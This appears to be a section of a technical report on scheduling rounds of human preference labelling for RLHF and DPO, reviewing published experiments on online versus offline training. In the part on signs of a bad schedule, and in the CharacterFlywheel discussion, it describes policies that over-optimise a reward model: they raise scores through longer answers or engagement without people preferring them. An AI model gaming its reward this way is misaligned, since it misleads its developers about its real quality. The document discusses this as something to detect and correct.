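*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a more recent account, covers chat models on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Starting from Llama 3.1, the developers trained 15 generations of models on data from internal and real users, with releases between July 2024 and April 2025. In seven-day trials with real users, seven of eight new models increased engagement over the baseline. Because one did not, even an experienced team has good reason to test every update. However, the models' reward was based on engagement, and people may spend more time with a model without preferring its answers.

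### A schedule for 200,000 labels

Suppose a developer has 20,000 old comparisons and can collect 200,000 new labels from users in five rounds. Regret matters because the users have to use the answers. If the gap after n comparisons is C/n and the old comparisons are as informative as the new ones, regret is lowest when every round multiplies the total number of comparisons by the same factor, (220,000/20,000)^(1/5), or about 1.62.

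If the old comparisons are worth only a tenth as much, the developer in effect starts with 2,000. Each round then multiplies the total by (202,000/2,000)^(1/5), or about 2.52, and the early batches are much smaller.

| Round | New labels if old comparisons count fully | New labels if they count a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,300 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 19,900 | 7,600 |
| 3 | 32,100 | 19,200 |
| 4 | 51,900 | 48,400 |
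| 5 | 83,800 | 121,700 |

The developer may not know in advance which case applies, so the next table shows how each plan does in both.

| Schedule | Regret if old comparisons count fully | Regret if they count a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Growing batches, starting at 12,300 | 3.1C | 10.0C |
| Growing batches, starting at 3,000 | 3.3C | 7.6C |
| Five equal batches of 40,000 | 3.6C | 22C |
| One batch of 200,000 | 10C | 100C |
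| Continuous updating | 2.4C | 4.6C |

Starting small is the better choice when the quality of the old data is uncertain. It adds only 0.2C to the regret if the data turn out to be good, and reduces it by 2.4C if they turn out to be poor. Equal batches do nearly as well as growing ones when the old data are good, but have almost three times the regret when the data are poor, because the first 40,000 users get answers from a poorly trained policy.

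The developer can also use the first batch to estimate how useful the old data are. The developer holds out 1,000 of the 3,000 new comparisons, fits one reward model to the other 2,000 and another to all 20,000 old ones, and tests both on the held-out pairs. If the two models are equally accurate, an old comparison is about a tenth as useful as a new one. This estimate is rough because each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 3 points. The developer can then recalculate the remaining batches.

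With C = 100, as in the earlier ten-feature example, the one-batch plan loses an average of 0.005 in reward per label if the old data are good, and the best growing plan loses 0.0015. Neither loss is large. If the old data are poor, the average losses are 0.05 and 0.004, so the schedule matters much more. With 1,000 features, C would be about 10,000, and the formula would apply only once the total passed 100,000. The first plan doesn't reach that total until its fourth round, so the batch sizes would be only a rough guide.

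Growing batches also need more labellers or more time. If the labellers can handle 12,300 comparisons a week, the fifth round of the first plan takes almost seven weeks and the whole schedule takes 16. Meta avoided this delay by adding labellers, but new labellers may have different standards.

Refitting the reward model to all the data each time means training on 525,000 comparisons over the five rounds of the first plan, instead of 220,000 if it were trained on each one once. A developer who can collect 200,000 labels usually has enough compute for that.

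If paid labellers do the work, the earlier advice to run two or three large rounds applies. A single batch would be risky because all 200,000 pairs would come from a policy trained only on the old data.

### Signs of a bad schedule

Before adding a new batch to the training data, the developer should test the existing reward model on it. If accuracy is lower than it was on the previous batch, the policy may have moved to responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. *Llama 2* warns that this can happen quickly. Accuracy can also fall because better responses are harder to tell apart. Anthropic's final reward model, trained on data from all three stages, was right on 74% of held-out comparisons from the first stage, 70% from the best-of-n stage and 67% from the RLHF stage.

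The mix of easy and hard pairs alone can have a large effect on a reward model's average accuracy. Meta's labellers recorded how strongly they preferred one response to the other. Meta's helpfulness reward model was right on 80.7% of pairs where one response was "significantly better", 67.5% where it was "better", 60.9% where it was "slightly better" and 54.7% where the difference was negligible. Suppose those four groups make up 40, 30, 20 and 10% of one batch and 10, 20, 30 and 40% of a later one. Average accuracy falls from 70% to 62%, even though accuracy within each group is unchanged. The developer should therefore compare accuracy within each group.

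If accuracy has fallen within groups too, the developer can refit the reward model with half the new batch and test it on the other half. If accuracy recovers, the old reward model was out of date. The next rounds should then be smaller and closer together, or policy training should stop earlier in each round. If accuracy doesn't recover, the labels may be noisy or the pairs too hard, and more frequent rounds won't help.

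A more serious sign is that the estimated reward keeps rising while people's preference for the model does not. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gain of 1 should give the new policy a 73% win rate over the old one. If people prefer it only 55% of the time, the real gain is about 0.2. Bai and colleagues found such a mismatch and attributed much of it to the policy moving away from the reward model's training data.

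They also describe an early warning that needs no new labels. The developer splits the comparisons in half, fits a reward model to each half, and trains the policy against one while tracking its score on the other. In Anthropic's runs the two scores matched until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used for training gave higher scores than the other. Average scores can miss the start of the problem, because the two models' scores may differ mainly on the highest-scoring responses. Wolf and colleagues therefore compare the whole distribution of scores. Neither check can find a bias that both halves share, such as a preference for long answers, so some human testing is still necessary.

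When this happens, the developer should go back to a snapshot from before the scores diverged, or restart from the reference policy with a larger β. The over-optimised responses are worth including in the next batch, because labelling them helps correct the reward model's errors. If the responses have also become much longer, the developer can subtract a length penalty from the reward. Dong and colleagues tested such a penalty after finding that training made their model's answers much longer.

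Labellers may also find almost no difference between the responses in a growing share of pairs. That share rose sharply over Meta's 14 batches as Llama 2 improved. This is mainly a problem if the two responses are nearly the same text, rather than different answers of similar quality. Skimming 50 pairs will usually show which it is. If the text is nearly identical, the developer can raise the temperature, pair responses from different model snapshots, or sample more responses and keep the two that differ most. If the answers are different but equally good, harder prompts may help.

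Filtering out close pairs is common. Anthropic dropped comparisons where the labeller chose the weakest level of preference, and Meta discarded pairs with similar responses when it trained Llama 3. The developer should check which prompts the filter removes, because they may be the hard ones. When Meta limited Llama 3's coding fine-tuning data to answers that passed a strict quality check, benchmark scores fell at first because the check had removed hard prompts.

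Labellers' standards can drift between rounds. Repeating the relabelling check in every round, on the same old pairs and without telling the labellers, is a better test for this than agreement among labellers, which also falls when the models they compare become more alike. A drop in agreement on the relabelling check from 75% to 70% could be chance with 400 pairs, but would be a fairly clear sign of drift with 1,000.

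A small workforce makes drift more likely. Early in Anthropic's project, about 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data, so the loss of one or two could change the average standard. To limit drift, the developer can keep some of the same labellers from round to round, change the instructions only between batches, and have new labellers practise on pairs with agreed answers. If drift has happened, they can treat the affected batch like any other old data whose labels no longer fit.

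## What experiments show about updating more often

The case for two or three large rounds of paid labelling rests on theorems about linear rewards. The developers who ran more rounds did not do so as a test. A proper test would split the same number of labels into different numbers of rounds and compare the final models. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to such a test.

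### One round, eight rounds and 3,125 rounds

The Google DeepMind team trained a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters on 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt. They used a reward model in place of human labellers. It was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model, and trained on real human feedback. For each pair, they used the reward model to compute a Bradley–Terry probability, then drew the label at random with that probability.

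| Method | Rounds | Pair to label | Training in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | 1 | Two samples from the starting model | Reward model, then policy |
| Periodic | About 8, of 25,600 labels each | Two samples from the latest policy | Both again from scratch, on all labels so far |
| Online | 3,125, of 64 labels each | Two of 16 samples from the latest policy, chosen at random | Small adjustments to both |
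| Information-directed | 3,125, of 64 labels each | The two of 16 samples with the most uncertain outcome | Small adjustments to both |

All four methods train the policy on newly sampled responses, which the reward model scores. They differ in how recent the model that wrote the labelled responses is. Success is measured by the win rate against the starting model on 1,000 held-out prompts, with the simulated labeller as judge.

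The periodic, online and information-directed methods all did much better than the single round. Asghari and colleagues plot the win rates as curves and quantify only one difference. The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match a single round of 200,000.

That tenfold saving is relative to a single round, because the periodic method is still in its first round after 20,000 labels, so the saving doesn't help a developer choose between eight rounds and 3,125. The periodic method's rounds are also equal in size, and a smaller first round would have let it improve sooner.

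Asghari and colleagues add that periodic retraining works better as the period gets shorter, but that the computation it requires soon becomes a burden. Over eight rounds, retraining the reward model on all the labels so far means processing about 917,000 comparisons, 4.6 times as many as with only one round. With a new round every 64 labels, the total would be about 313 million. Continuous updating avoids this extra computation by adjusting the existing models instead of retraining them from scratch.

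### Frequent updates or better pairs

The online and information-directed methods update equally often, so the difference between them comes almost entirely from the choice of pairs. The information-directed method attaches 100 small networks to the reward model, and each estimates which of two responses would be preferred. Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs, and the method picks the pair on which the estimates vary most. For a prompt asking whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." The extra networks add well under 5% to the number of parameters, far less than an ensemble of separate reward models would.

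Asghari and colleagues call the resulting improvement large, but other evidence is less encouraging. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) finds that active selection of pairs does not easily outperform random selection in online DPO. The training method may explain part of the disagreement, since Asghari and colleagues report that none of the online methods they tried without a separate reward model was competitive.

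The gain from updating more often is harder to isolate, because the difference between the online and periodic methods' curves reflects more than the number of rounds. The online method trains the policy mainly on the best and worst of 16 responses, while the periodic method uses two random ones. The online method also adds a correction to the training signal.

### Collapse during continuous training

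The correction was added because earlier online methods improve for a while and then suddenly get much worse. A developer can also go back to a checkpoint from before the collapse, or delay it with a lower learning rate, but in the experiments both gave a worse model than the correction did.

In this kind of training, each response in a pair gets a signal of p − 1/2, where p is the predicted probability that it beats the other response. A positive signal makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If one response has p = 0.73, it gets +0.23 and the other gets −0.23. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal. A nudge of 0.01, for example, changes these signals to +0.24 and −0.22. With the nudge, the model kept improving without a reduction in the learning rate.

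They don't explain why such a small change is enough. One possible reason is that when the model writes responses for labelling, it picks each token from the five most likely ones. Making a losing response less likely can therefore shift probability to tokens that the model never samples and the reward model never scores. Averaged over random samples, the nudge moves probability back towards the five most likely tokens. If the model sampled from its full distribution, the nudge would average out to zero.

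The KL penalty does not rule out such a collapse here, because it measures divergence from a moving average of the model's recent weights. It limits how fast the policy changes, but not how far it can eventually go. Because the reference moves, these experiments also don't directly test the theorems about a fixed reference policy.

### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would need only a million labels to match a single round of a billion. They fit each method's win rate after n labels with the curve

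w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b),

where a and b are constants estimated separately for each method. Under this formula, the saving grows as a power of n. For it to rise from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed method as for the single round. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold.

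The experiments showed a tenfold saving. The single-round data stop at 200,000 labels, so the thousandfold saving is an extrapolation of that curve to 5,000 times as many labels.

### Refreshing the model that writes the responses

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how many training steps passed before the model that writes the responses received the latest weights. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on maths problems and chat. For maths, a program checked the final answers, and each pair had one correct and one incorrect response. For chat, a reward model scored several responses, and the best and worst formed a pair.

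In offline DPO, the starting model generates all the responses. In fully online DPO, the model that generates responses receives new weights after every training step, and in semi-online DPO it receives them less often. The experiments also include group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt.

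| Training | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| New weights every 100 steps | 58.9% | – | – |
| New weights every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| New weights every 5 steps | – | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| New weights every step | 58.7% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO, new weights every step | 58.1% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

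On maths, refreshing the writer's weights every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing them at every step. The four results with refreshed weights differ by at most 1.7 points, and each has a standard error of 1.1 to 1.3 points, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The chat results are less consistent. With a refresh every ten steps, the model gained 95% of the fully online model's advantage over offline DPO on AlpacaEval 2, but only 39% on Arena-Hard. With a refresh every five steps, the figures were 85% and 95%. Refreshing every 100 steps made chat training unstable at the settings used.

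Even the slowest of these chat schedules has far more rounds than a developer could run with human labellers. Training lasted 1,500 steps on 1,000 prompts, with about 31 prompts per step, so a refresh every ten steps means 150 rounds of about 310 pairs, or about 47,000 pairs in total. The results are therefore little help in choosing between three rounds and eight. The reward model also stayed the same throughout, so the experiment measures the value of fresh responses, not of fresh human judgements.

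*Is it RL or Data?* (2026) tests a more practical number of rounds by fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers, again without human preferences. Three rounds, each using answers from the previous round's model, scored 3.2 percentage points higher than one round on test problems (uncertainty range 0.2 to 6.2). On problems of a different kind, the gain was only 0.3 points. GRPO, which samples from the current model at every step, scored a further 7.7 points above the three rounds.

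By that measure, three rounds closed about 30% of the gap between one round and continuous sampling. This is only a rough guide to the value of fresh samples, because the three rounds included more training steps than the single round, and GRPO learns from wrong answers as well as right ones.

### Why stale responses hold a model back

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, had already investigated why fresh responses help. They trained 770-million-parameter T5 models on four preference datasets, using an 11-billion-parameter "golden" model in place of people. The offline learner trained directly on the golden model's labels. The online learner fitted a preference model to the same labels and used it to judge pairs of its own new responses. Neither received further golden labels, so both are offline by this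 report's definition.

At the same KL divergence from the starting model, the online policy generally had a higher win rate. Its best win rate was also higher on all four datasets, with larger margins for summarisation and helpfulness.

Tang and colleagues then saved every pair from the online run and trained a new model on them in random order. On most of the datasets, the result was hardly better than ordinary offline training. Shuffling the pairs only slightly did not hurt performance. This result and the finding that semi-online DPO can match fully online DPO both suggest that responses can be a little out of date without doing harm.

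In the linear theory, the order of the comparisons doesn't matter because the best-fitting reward depends only on the complete set. The effect of shuffling therefore probably comes from the way gradient steps change a neural network before it reaches the best fit. The effect also depends on the loss. When Tang and colleagues trained only on the winning response in each pair, shuffled data worked about as well as the online run. With the original loss, the difference was smaller for larger models on two of the three datasets tested.

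The offline learner remained at a disadvantage even when it trained on better responses. When both responses in every pair came from the finished online policy, which had a very high win rate, the offline learner improved only slightly on its starting point. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked better. A developer who can collect only one batch should therefore include the current model's own responses in the pairs, even if a stronger model could write the responses.

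### Gains from one round to the next

Xiong and colleagues compared one round of data collection with several, using the same total number of labels. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, and a 13-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels. The offline methods learned from 77,000 static comparisons. The hybrid method started with 25,000 of these and collected 52,000 new ones over three rounds. The table gives the average reward according to the labelling model.

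| Method | Labels | Reward on similar prompts | Reward on prompts from UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 77,000 static | 2.15 | 1.71 |
| Multi-step rejection sampling with DPO | 77,000 static | 2.59 | 2.41 |
| Hybrid DPO, three rounds | 25,000 static, 52,000 new | 2.67 | 2.46 |

GPT-4 also compared the hybrid model with the offline DPO model on 100 prompts. The hybrid model won on 42, lost on 13 and tied on 45.

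The method in the second row collects no new labels. Instead, it fits a reward model to the static comparisons, uses that model to label new responses, and moves the policy towards its target in several steps. On similar prompts, it achieved 85% of the hybrid method's improvement over offline DPO. A developer with a static dataset should therefore try this method first, because it requires only computing time.

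Each round of the hybrid method gave a higher reward than the one before at the same KL divergence. But each round also added labels, so the improvement is not due to fresher responses alone. Responses also grew 63% longer between the first and third rounds, which may have raised their scores. They ended up only 9% longer than the offline DPO model's responses, however.

Kim and colleagues followed models over more rounds. In their chat experiment, they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with labels from a reward model. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% over three rounds of online DPO, with a smaller gain each round. Offline DPO reached 41.3% after three passes over a single set of pairs.

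The online model received new labels in every round, so by the end it had used more labels than the offline model. After the first round it was still behind the offline model, but it had also had less training. In a smaller experiment on summaries of Reddit posts, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with online DPO improved over five rounds. The offline version reused the first round's pairs five times and got worse after the first pass.

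Further rounds can also lower the win rate. Kim and colleagues tested REBEL, a method that fits the policy to differences in reward scores and penalizes it for moving away from the previous round's policy. Its win rates over five rounds were 40.8%, 43.0%, 43.8%, 43.6% and 42.9%. A version that subtracts from the reward what the policy has already learned was still improving in the fifth round, when it reached 44.1%.

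Theory predicts a late decline when the reference policy moves, because each round adds the same reward again. But the evidence for it here is weak. The score dropped 0.9 points from the third round to the fifth, and Lanchantin and colleagues report standard errors of 1.0 to 1.5 points on the same benchmark. REBEL's penalty weight also increased 10,000-fold between the first round and the third.

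### What simulated labels leave out

Models or programs supplied the labels in all of these experiments. A lack of public data is probably one reason. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, no open model had come with fully open human preference data as of 2026.

Extra rounds seem to take almost no time or effort when labellers are simulated, because simulated labellers answer at once, need no briefing and apply the same standard to every batch. Rounds with people take longer, and how much longer depends on how the developer organises them. In *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025), 40 customer-support workers judged a language model's output as part of their normal job. Each handled about 11 cases a day, so 5,000 cases would take the group two to three weeks. The workers stayed about as productive as colleagues who did no labelling. Under the previous system, with separate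 labelling, each model update had taken three months.

Many simulations also remove the noise in human judgements. In the chat experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues and the summarisation experiment by Kim and colleagues, the simulated labeller always picks the response with the higher score. If two responses differ in reward by 0.1, people would pick the better one only 52.5% of the time. The two responses are often similar in late rounds, so these rounds are likely to look more useful in simulation than they would be with people. Asghari and colleagues avoid this problem by drawing labels at random, but their simulated labeller follows exactly the preference model that the learner assumes.

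Real labels can be noisy enough to hide an improvement. In one experiment in *CharacterFlywheel*, a paper on Meta's chat models, three people judged each pair. Further training made a reward model 4 percentage points more accurate on pairs where all three agreed, but its accuracy hardly changed when measured against a single person's label.

Evaluation is a further problem when the simulated labeller is also the judge, as it is for Asghari and colleagues and in part for Xiong and colleagues. A model can then score well by matching that judge's particular preferences. Before Meta launched its chat models, people preferred each new version to the previous one 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, while the win rates estimated with the reward model were 53.6% to 57.6%. The twelfth version had a win rate of 70.7% over its predecessor according to a reward model trained on user conversations, but engagement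 per active user fell by 2.9% in a trial with real users.

Two other results in *CharacterFlywheel* are the best evidence from people that fresh data helps. In the first, Meta trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from earlier versions. In a trial with real users, the copy trained on recent prompts produced 10.6% more engagement per active user. This test changed only the prompts, not the labels.

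The second result concerns human labels collected in batches about a month apart. For labels on existing conversations, reward models trained on all the batches so far predicted only 56% to 62% of the preferences in the next batch. Adding that batch to the training data raised accuracy on it to between 72% and 74%. New labels every month were clearly useful here, but the comparison doesn't show whether weekly labels would have been better.

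There appears to be no published experiment that fixes the budget for human labelling and varies only the number of rounds. Such a test would be expensive because each schedule produces different responses and so needs its own labels. Lambert estimates that a typical labelling contract costs $500,000, so comparing one, three and ten rounds would cost about $1.5 million before any training. The developer would also have to give each schedule the same amount of training, since otherwise the one with more rounds could perform better just because it trained for longer.
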